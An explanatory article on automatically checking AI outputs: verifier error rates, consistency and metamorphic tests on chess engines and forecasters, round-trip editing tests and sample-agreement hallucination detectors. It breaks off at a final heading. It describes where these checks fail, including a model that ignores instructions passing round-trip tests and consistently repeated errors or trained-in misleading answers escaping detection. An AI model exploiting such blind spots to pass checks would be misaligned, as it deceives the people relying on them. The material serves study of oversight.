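# Using AI to check the outputs of AI models, and the limits of such checks for safety

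## What does it mean to check an AI's output automatically?

Checking an AI's output automatically means using software, instead of a human reader, to accept or reject what the model produces. Developers do this when they train models, because no staff could read millions of practice answers. They also do it when a model writes many candidate answers to one problem, using a filter to keep those that look right. Office workers do something similar by hand when they paste one chatbot's answer into another and ask whether it is correct.

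The generator is the model whose output is being checked. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects that output. It may be a fixed program or an AI model, including the generator itself, run again with an instruction to judge. The ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of both.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses these terms in symbols. A generator turns a problem $x$ into a response $r$, which ends in a final answer $a(r)$. The response is correct if $a(r) = y^*(x)$, where $y^*(x)$ is the ground truth. The verifier takes the pair $(x, r)$ and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The researchers withhold the ground truth from the verifier because it would not be available in ordinary use, and use it only to score the verdicts.

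Other verifiers have a third input, usually an answer key or a set of tests prepared beforehand. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of this setting. The reference stands in for the ground truth, but it can itself be mistaken. The survey cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong.

### Three kinds of check

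Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when Saturday's afternoon train to the coast leaves, how long it takes and when it arrives. The chatbot answers 14:10, 2 hours 35 minutes, and 16:55.

A consistency check tests whether several outputs can all be true, without knowing which of them are true. For example, if a model says in three separate answers that a train leaves at 14:10, travels for 2 hours 35 minutes, and arrives at any time other than 16:45, at least one answer is wrong. The method is attractive because it can detect this error with arithmetic and no timetable, but it does not identify which answer is wrong.

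A rule-based verifier is a fixed program, so it gives the same reply the same verdict every time. For the train, it might pull "14:10" out of the chatbot's reply, look up the service in the operator's timetable and compare the two times. But a program that matches characters would reject a correct answer if the chatbot had written "ten past two". Gupta and Joshi give a mathematical example, in which a string-matching rule may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are equal.

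Some rule-based verifiers run the output instead of comparing it with an answer key. Unit tests run a piece of code on sample inputs and check the results. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check each step of a proof.

A model verifier is an AI model that reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict. In the version Zhou and colleagues study, the model writes out its reasoning and then ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". It would have little trouble recognizing that "ten past two" means 14:10. If its instructions include the timetable, it can compare the times much as a person would. Without the timetable, its verdict on 14:10 depends on what it learned about that railway line in training.

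In practice, the kinds of check overlap. A consistency check needs a way to detect contradictions. A short program can do this for train times, but comparing two paragraphs of prose usually requires a model.

### Consistent, correct and safe

Now suppose the chatbot says the train leaves at 14:10, takes 2 hours 35 minutes, and arrives at 16:45. The times agree, so the answers pass the consistency check. But if the operator changed the timetable last month, and the train now leaves at 14:25 and arrives at 17:00, two of the three answers are wrong. A contradiction proves that there is an error somewhere, but false answers can also agree with one another, so passing the check doesn't prove that the answers are correct.

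The economist Tom Cunningham predicts in *LLM verification* (2025) that people will start to attach AI-verified checklists to their office documents, with a column each for Claude, Gemini and GPT. The checklist has separate rows for "Factual claims are accurate" and "Logically consistent". A well-plotted novel, for example, would be logically consistent but not factually accurate.

A correct answer can also be unsafe. Suppose a user wants to find a former partner who has cut off contact, and asks a chatbot which train she takes home and where she gets off. The chatbot might work this out correctly from her public posts. Every time and station would match the timetable, but the answer would still help a stalker. Whether to give it depends on who is asking and what they are likely to do, which a check of the facts doesn't cover. A developer can instead ask a model verifier to judge whether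 the answer is harmful, but then somebody has to define harm.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Research papers report these rates in different ways. Gupta and Joshi call them the false positive and false negative rates. Zhou and colleagues report their complements. For example, a true negative rate of 70% means that the verifier rejects 70% of wrong outputs, so its false acceptance rate is 30%.

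Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and a verifier accepts 30% of the wrong outputs (its false acceptance rate) and rejects 5% of the correct ones (its false rejection rate).

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,850 | 1,150 | 10,000 |

The verifier passes 8,850 outputs, of which 300 (3.4%) are wrong, compared with 10% without any check. It rejects 1,150 outputs, of which 450 (39%) were correct.

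It is easy to confuse the 30% with the 3.4%. The 30% describes what happens to wrong outputs, and the 3.4% describes what a user receives. To get from one to the other, one has to know how often the generator errs. If $w$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $b$ the false rejection rate, then the share of wrong outputs among those that pass is

$$\frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)(1-b)}$$

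If the same verifier checks a generator that is wrong half the time, 24% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. If the generator is wrong once in a hundred times, that share falls to 0.3%, but 495 of the 565 rejected outputs are correct, so anyone who reviews the rejections by hand will spend most of their time on false alarms.

A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The verifier in the table gives the right verdict on 9,250 of 10,000 outputs, so its accuracy is 92.5%. A program that accepted every output would score 90%. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The verifier scores 82.5% on this measure, and the program that accepts everything scores 50%.

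A verifier's two rates also depend on what it is checking. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models act as both generators and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the generator was stronger, verifiers accepted a larger share of its wrong answers. Verifiers also accepted a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026. If the pattern with generator strength still holds, a false acceptance rate measured on a weak generator's mistakes will understate the rate for a strong generator's.

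Both rates depend on what we count as wrong. Most studies look only at the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false acceptance.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the case for automatic checking depends on checking an answer being easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if one tries the primes in order, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. As the numbers get longer, the work of finding the factors grows much faster than the work of multiplying them.

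This is usually called verification asymmetry. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* also gives the examples of Sudoku, crosswords, and a website like Instagram, whose code takes a team of engineers years to write although anyone can quickly see whether the site works. The website is a weaker example than the puzzles. A checker can go through all of the few dozen constraints on a finished Sudoku grid, but opening ten pages of a website shows only that those ten pages load. Showing that no input can make the site leak a password is much harder, perhaps harder than writing the code.

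How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one varies from task to task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts the multiplication of two matrices (grids of numbers) with Sudoku and 3SAT, a puzzle in which one must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Known methods for solving Sudoku and 3SAT take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while checking a solution stays quick. Matrix multiplication has no comparable gap. The paper concludes that for some tasks, a verifier needs essentially the same knowledge as a solver.

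Factual questions are often like this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* connects its result to an earlier finding that models could improve themselves by checking their own answers on Sudoku, but not on recalling facts. If a chatbot gives 14:10 as the departure time and the verifier has no timetable, it has no working or constraints to check, so the check depends on whether the verifier learned the right time in training.

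Checking a fact may still be somewhat easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap between producing and checking, as in factoring, from a factual gap, which resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it out of a list. People can often pick out a name they couldn't remember, and a model may likewise recognise a fact that it would not have produced unprompted. But recognition still depends on memory. If the old timetable appeared often in the training data, 14:10 will look familiar to the model, and a second model that learned from similar text may well make the same mistake. Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors.

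Some answers can be checked only if the verifier is given a source. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) classifies tasks by whether the verifier needs such context and whether it can be obtained. In a fully verifiable task, the question alone determines the answer, as with a sum. In an ideally verifiable task, the verifier can check the answer once it has the missing context, as when it uses a timetable to check a train's departure time. The paper compares this context to a certificate in complexity theory, which is extra information that makes a solution quick to confirm even when it was hard to find. The remaining tasks are unverifiable because no obtainable context settles them. For example, no one can verify before next Saturday whether that day's train will run late.

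These classes describe what information determines the answer, not how much effort computing it takes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* notes that a question can completely determine its answer even when computing that answer is infeasible.

### How common the practice is

Automatic checking is routine in model training. Gupta and Joshi describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each practice answer and training reinforces the answers that pass. They write that most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

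Evidence about people who use AI at work is more limited. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. According to the report, leaders use one AI to fact-check another even though they know that AI makes mistakes. AI is an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

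For *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a smaller survey, Databox asked just over 100 business users in June how they had verified AI output in the previous 30 days. The most common method, used by 37%, was to put the same question to a different AI. Another 15% had run the same prompt again in the same AI, and only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. With so small a sample, each figure could easily be off by several points. Databox also has an interest in the conclusion that people should go back to the source, because it sells software that connects AI to company data.

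In a small test within the survey, respondents saw an AI-written business summary with three planted errors, next to the data they needed to find them. Those who said they usually recompute from source data caught nearly three times as many errors as those who said they ask another AI. This compares two groups of people, and the first group may just read more carefully, so it does not measure how many errors a second AI would have found. Software would not need to find many errors to do better than the respondents did overall, since 5% of them found all three and 25% found none.

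## How can contradictions between answers expose an error nobody can check directly?

The people in Databox's survey could have checked the source data, but some outputs have no source to check. Nobody can look up today who will win an election in 2028, and no human plays chess well enough to judge the moves of a strong chess program. A consistency check can still find errors in such cases, because people often know how the true answers to several questions must relate to each other without knowing any of the answers.

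Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this observation into a general method. The tester picks a relation $P$ between inputs and a relation $Q$ between answers, such that whenever the inputs satisfy $P$, the true answers must satisfy $Q$. Write $a_i$ for the answer that a model gives to input $x_i$. The model is consistent with respect to this pair if its own answers always do the same:

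$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage ($P$), so the first probability cannot be higher than the second ($Q$). The true chances satisfy $Q$, whatever they are. Because the model's answers violate $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, although, as with the train times, the check does not show which. The tester only has to understand how a football tournament works, which is much easier than forecasting one.

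Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception. Any violation of such a rule is a real error, but the method misses errors that looser rules might have caught.

### A technique from software testing

Software testers ran into the same difficulty decades earlier, and they call it the oracle problem. A tester often has no practical way to find out what a program should have returned. Chen, Cheung and Yiu's 1998 report *Metamorphic Testing* noted that testers usually set aside tests that find no error. It proposed using those tests to generate new ones, then comparing the old and new results.

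A survey by Segura, Sánchez and colleagues gives the sine function as an example. Few people know the sine of 12, but $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, so a program must return the same value for 12 and for $\pi - 12$. This test would catch a program that computed the cosine by mistake, but not one that returned 0 for every input.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a metamorphic relation as an input relation that implies an output relation, the same form as $P$ and $Q$. Fluri and colleagues describe their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing. They add a focus on questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to find.

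### Chess engines

Chess suits the method because its rules help determine which positions should have the same value, and its programs are already far stronger than people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They compared its scores for positions that should be equivalent. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the expected result. Playing the program's own recommended move should change it only slightly, if at all. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no castling rights and no pawns, which move in only one direction. Swapping White's setup with Black's also makes no difference, as long as the turn to move changes sides too.

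| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. Gaps that large appeared on about 180 of the 200,000 rotated or reflected boards, and less often in the other checks. Some of these rare gaps matter. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force mate.

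Leela looks ahead by examining possible continuations. When the researchers had it examine eight times as many, 3,200 instead of 400, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

The researchers also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the largest disagreements and varies them to find larger ones. It found up to nine times as many failures, but the increase was only in severe ones. Gaps above 0.75 rose from 0.01% of positions to 0.09%, while gaps above 0.05 fell from 15.0% to 8.9%. The failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate search could find.

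Not everyone agrees that these disagreements are faults. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier tests on Stockfish, another very strong program, and concluded that the method is not yet effective at finding its faults. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper, and the disagreements for each position disappeared beyond a certain depth. A shallow search gives a rough estimate, and two rough estimates of equivalent positions can differ even if the code works as intended. The contradiction still proves that at least one score is wrong, but not that the program has a bug.

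### Early tests on forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tried the method on two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used 380 forecasting questions, mostly from the Autocast dataset, with 1,220 variants, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 gave strongly inconsistent answers to 10.9% of the pairs of opposite questions, 12.5% of the sets of paraphrases, and 16.0% of the questions about quantities that can only move one way, such as the world record for the 100 metres. Its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which ties the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 58.8% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four.

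Randomness explains only a small part of this. When the researchers asked the model the identical question four times, they found less than 20% as many strong violations as with paraphrased questions. A fix for one rule did not carry over to the others. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

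For the bail test, the researchers altered the records of 1,560 real suspects to make them clearly better or clearly worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. The rule that a worse record should never help a suspect is a judgment about fairness, but few people would dispute it. Anyone who accepts it can see that the model made an error without having to decide who deserved bail.

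### Putting a price on a contradiction

A forecaster that gives 50% and 51% to an event and its opposite is hardly as bad as one that gives 90% to both. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a benchmark that measures the size of a contradiction in money. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers collected base questions, 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles. The outcomes were already known, so they could score accuracy as well.
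2. GPT-4o turned the base questions into groups of related ones. From "Will P happen?" and "Will Q happen?", for example, it wrote "Will both happen?" and "Will at least one happen?" Another model call threw out groups that did not fit their rule. There were ten rules in all.
3. The forecaster, a language model, gave a probability for each question in a separate query.
4. A program calculated how much a trader could earn from the contradictions in each group.

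Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election. If we treat these probabilities as prices, the forecaster will buy or sell, for \$0.60, a contract on either party that pays \$1 if that party wins. A trader who sells the forecaster both contracts receives \$1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most \$1.00 and keeps at least \$0.20. The trader needs no opinion about the election to make this profit. A guaranteed profit like this is called arbitrage, and a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent never offers it.

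In the market that Paleka and colleagues use, prices move as the trader trades, so nobody can sell without limit at \$0.60. A trader who moves a price from $q$ to $p$ earns $\log(p/q)$ if the event happens and $\log\big((1-p)/(1-q)\big)$ if it does not. The violation score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee in every possible outcome. For an event with forecast $q_1$ and its opposite with forecast $q_2$, it comes to

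$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{q_1(1-q_2)} + \sqrt{(1-q_1)\,q_2}\right)$$

If exactly one of the two parties must win, the trader does best to move both prices from 60% to 50%. The profit is then $\log(0.5/0.6) + \log(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.041$ whichever party wins. The researchers count a group as a failure if it scores 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 50% and 60%. Because of the logarithms, errors near certainty raise the score more. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from a total of 100%, but they score 0.057.

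Models from 2024 often failed to meet this standard. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed on 58% of the pairs of opposite questions from the forecasting websites.

The researchers then asked whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score means better accuracy. Across forecasters, the average arbitrage score correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The correlations for individual rules varied widely. The rule for conditional probabilities reached 0.92 and 0.71, while the rule for opposites had 0.60 on one set of questions and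 −0.36 on the other.

These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. So the arbitrage score predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam that doesn't test forecasting.

### Newer models

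More recent models seem to handle the simplest rules well. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests models as forecasters, reports that most of them deal correctly with mutually exclusive outcomes and with cases where one event includes another, and calls this ability largely mature.

Contradictions reappear when several models each answer part of a question. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models each estimate the chance that a different sector will produce the year's largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup. The four sectors cover every possibility, so the estimates should total 100%. But each model saw only its own sector, and the estimates total 250%.

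Kotawala ran a larger test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The test used 67 sets of outcomes, with exactly one outcome in each set due to occur. Kotawala assigned each outcome to one of the models at random, and did this four times for each set. The combined forecasts were inconsistent in 97.8% of trials, counting any gap, however small. In 43.3% of trials the gap exceeded 0.05 on Kotawala's scale, which for a set of four outcomes means a total below 90% or above 110%. Kotawala had already made each model's own forecasts consistent, so the result shows that the models disagree with one another, not that any of them contradicts itself.

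A contradiction of this kind is useful even though it doesn't show which forecast is wrong. If four forecasts that should add up to 100% add up to 120%, a program can subtract five points from each to get the nearest set that adds up correctly. Because the true outcomes also add up to 100%, this correction can never increase the total squared error, though it may make a single forecast worse. In the test with the four stronger models, it lowered the Brier score by 0.012.

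Chess is much harder for language models. Hu and colleagues gave six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pairs of boards without pawns, in which the second board was the first rotated by 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if the two scores differed by no more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often refused to score the rotated board because they judged it illegal. In 818 answers, the reason they gave was that one side had more than one king, though every board had one king of each colour. Five of the six models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may understate what they can do.

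### Round trips

Another kind of relation uses an instruction and its reverse. If a model translates a paragraph into French and back, the result should mean the same as the original, and we can check this without having a correct French translation. Here $P$ is that the second instruction undoes the first, and $Q$ is that the final text means the same as the starting text.

*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) chains such round trips into a tree. A model translates an English paragraph into French, Spanish and German, translates each version back into English, and repeats the process twice more on the results. A program then compares the meaning of the final texts with that of the original. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.0 out of 100 for similarity, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5. In one branch, Qwen 2.5 7B shortened a paragraph from about 290 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40 in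 a round trip through French. For two language pairs, the scores of six models correlated above 0.8 with rankings from WMT 2024, an annual comparison of translation systems, although one very weak model accounts for much of the agreement on Czech–Ukrainian.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applies round trips to office work in 52 fields. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best of 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Most of the damage came from a few bad steps that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, rather than from a gradual build-up of small errors.

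A round trip can also succeed for the wrong reason, because a model that ignores both instructions returns the document unchanged and gets a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits to check for this, and found that only 3.0% were left undone, empty or unrelated to the task. But 16.7% were only partly done, which makes them easier to reverse. Even among nearly perfect round trips, 9.5% of the steps were incomplete.

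The return step can also erase an error. If the model files a flight under office supplies when it splits the ledger, merging the files by date puts the entry back where it was. The merged ledger then matches the original, even though the files the user asked for were wrong. Laban and colleagues assume that such cancellations are unlikely. Their manual inspection partly supports this, since low scores did correspond to real damage, but it doesn't show how many high scores hide an error.

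### Consistent and wrong

A set of forecasts can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong, just as the chatbot's train times still agreed with one another after the timetable changed. Suppose two forecasters answer three questions about a new railway line with no track laid yet.

| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the line open by the end of June? | 90% | 5% | No |
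| Will it open by the end of December? | 95% | 10% | No |
| Will it still be closed at the end of December? | 5% | 80% | Yes |

Forecaster A is perfectly consistent. A gives a higher chance of opening by December than by June, and A's last two answers add up to 100%. Forecaster B's last two answers add up to 90%, which gives an arbitrage score of 0.02, twice the threshold for failure. But A's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.87, while B's is 0.02. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, far better than A.

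A forecaster can also pass many consistency checks by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues mention that this satisfies several of their ten rules, and going through them all shows that it satisfies seven. It fails both rules that multiply conditional probabilities, which were among the best predictors of accuracy. We probably learn less about a forecaster from checks it can pass without considering the question.

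Real models can also be consistent without being accurate. In the study by Hu and colleagues, Kimi K2 Turbo scored chess boards and their mirror images. Its two scores for each pair differed by 95 centipawns on average, but its scores differed from Stockfish's by 396, so it was making much the same mistake on both boards. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the arbitrage. The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably make them more accurate or improve their consistency on other rules.

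If a consistency rule holds without exception, its false rejection rate is zero, because it never rejects a set of answers that are all correct. Its false acceptance rate could be anything, and people use consistency checks because they lack the ground truth needed to measure it.

### Who writes the relations

All this assumes that $P$ implies $Q$. Even in chess, where the rules guarantee this, the pairs must be constructed carefully. Hu and colleagues found that reflecting the board from left to right removed castling rights in 349 of 500 pairs, so the two positions in those pairs were not strictly equivalent. They used Stockfish to discard pairs whose values had diverged.

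Such rules are less exact for language. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that replacing a word with a synonym that keeps the sentiment should not change whether a program classes a sentence as positive or negative. A person has to decide which synonyms count, because someone who calls a hotel "cheap" may be complaining, while someone who calls it "inexpensive" probably isn't. People have already written down many such rules, and *LLMORPH* (2026), a tool for testing language models with them, implements 36 of the 191 collected for it.

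A benchmark with thousands of questions needs more test cases than people can write, so models write them. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 produce paraphrases and then filtered them by hand. Paleka and colleagues used a model for most of the filtering too. This reduces the human work, but a violation no longer proves that the forecaster made an error, because the mistake may be in the question. Suppose a model is asked for the opposite of "Will the Senate pass the bill by June?" and writes "Will the Senate reject the bill by June?" The Senate may do neither, so a forecaster that answers 30% and 20% may be right, but the check will reject those answers because they don't add up to 100%.

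Some evidence suggests that this happens. Kotawala reused question groups from Paleka and colleagues and found that adjusting forecasts to fit the rules improved accuracy on pairs of opposites and on the "P and Q" questions, but not on the "P or Q" questions. Kotawala attributes the exception to a small share of "P or Q" groups in which the recorded outcomes themselves break the rule. If so, even a forecaster with perfect foresight would have broken the rule in those groups.

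The result can also depend on which model writes the test. When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the paragraphs for translation, as it did in most of Hong and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.9 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5. When the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B wrote them, the 70B model scored 30.8 and the 8B model 61.7.

Models could also write harder tests than people would think of. Paleka and colleagues suggest having one model look for questions on which it expects the forecaster to contradict itself, much as the genetic algorithm did for chess positions. Fluri and colleagues expect that as models improve and contradictions become rarer, testers will have to accept looser rules to find any. Humans or trusted models would then have to decide which violations are real.

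## Does asking a model the same question several times reveal its mistakes?

The checks on forecasts and chess positions need somebody to write down how the answers to different questions must relate. Nobody has to do this for the simplest relation, which is that a model asked the same question twice should give two answers that mean the same thing. This relation applies to any question with one right answer.

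A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because the software picks its words partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer hardly changes from one run to the next. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigned.

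### Why a guess should vary

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. Training text mentions Lionel Messi very often, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the word "footballer" is highly probable and will come up in nearly every run. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, and each run may produce a different one. A model's "knowledge" of a fact here means that training has made one answer much more probable than the others.

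A model will usually give an answer whether or not it knows the right one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this to training that rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance. It is therefore hard to tell from a single reply whether the model is guessing, but comparing ten replies might show it. Researchers still rely on the assumption that true statements recur between samples and invented ones diverge. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses SelfCheckGPT as one of its baselines on that basis.

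### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues tested the assumption on GPT-3, then a leading model. They had it write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, and human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

For each passage, the researchers generated 20 more samples from the same prompt at temperature 1 and compared every sentence of the passage with each sample. In the best of five versions, GPT-3.5-turbo read one sample at a time and answered yes or no to whether it supported the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of samples that do not support it, so a sentence about someone's birthplace that only 3 of the 20 samples support scores 0.85.

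If one accepts the sentences with the lowest scores, about 67% of them are accurate, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Sentences accepted at random would be accurate 27% of the time. Comparing each sentence with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with the samples, raised the 67% only to 73%.

GPT-3's biographies suit this method because annotators judged 40% of the sentences to be complete inventions, and an invented detail is unlikely to recur across samples. But the method takes a lot of computation, since checking a passage of eight sentences requires 20 extra passages and 160 yes-or-no verdicts. Using four samples instead of 20 avoids most of that computation, and it lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

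### Semantic entropy

While SelfCheckGPT scores sentences, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how uncertain the model is about a question. The aim is to detect "confabulations", the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run could have given a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D.

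Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If we calculate it from the exact wording, though, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two different answers, and a model that is certain of the capital of France looks unsure. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate it from meanings, in three steps:

1. **Sample.** They ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
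2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 makes this judgment. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.
3. **Compute the entropy.** If $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The main version of the method estimates $p_i$ from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Many companies do not reveal these probabilities, so a second version counts the answers in each group instead. If seven of the ten answers fall into a group, that group's $p_i$ is 0.7. The researchers found that the two versions perform about equally well.

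Suppose we ask the chatbot ten times when Saturday's afternoon train leaves. Seven answers mean 14:10 (some of them may read "ten past two"), two mean 14:25, and one means 14:40. The entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

| How the ten answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) |
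|---|---|
| 10 the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 different answers | 2.30 |

If the operator has moved the train to 14:25, the most common answer in the 7–2–1 split is wrong, but the entropy of 0.80 at least gives the user a reason to look up the time. But if all ten answers are 14:10, the entropy is 0, which is the lowest possible value and the same as for a fact the model gets right every time.

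The method can also group answers incorrectly. One question in the study asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that rewrites a biography may describe the person's family in one version and career in the next. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions.

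### How well it separates right from wrong

Semantic entropy is a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off above which to reject an answer. A lower cut-off rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones, so each cut-off has its own false acceptance and false rejection rates. Researchers often summarise performance across all cut-offs in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

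AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. For example, if two correct answers have entropies of 0 and 0.33, and two wrong ones have entropies of 0.80 and 0, there are four pairs to compare. The wrong answer at 0.80 is above both correct ones, which gives 2 points. The wrong answer at 0 ties with one correct answer and is below the other, which gives half a point. The AUROC is 2.5 out of 4, or about 0.63.

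Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording and 0.70 when the model judged whether its own answer was true.

The wrong answers in this test included some that the model repeats consistently, which the method cannot detect, so the researchers regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations. They say the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception or because its training led it to mislead users.

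### Does agreement go with correctness?

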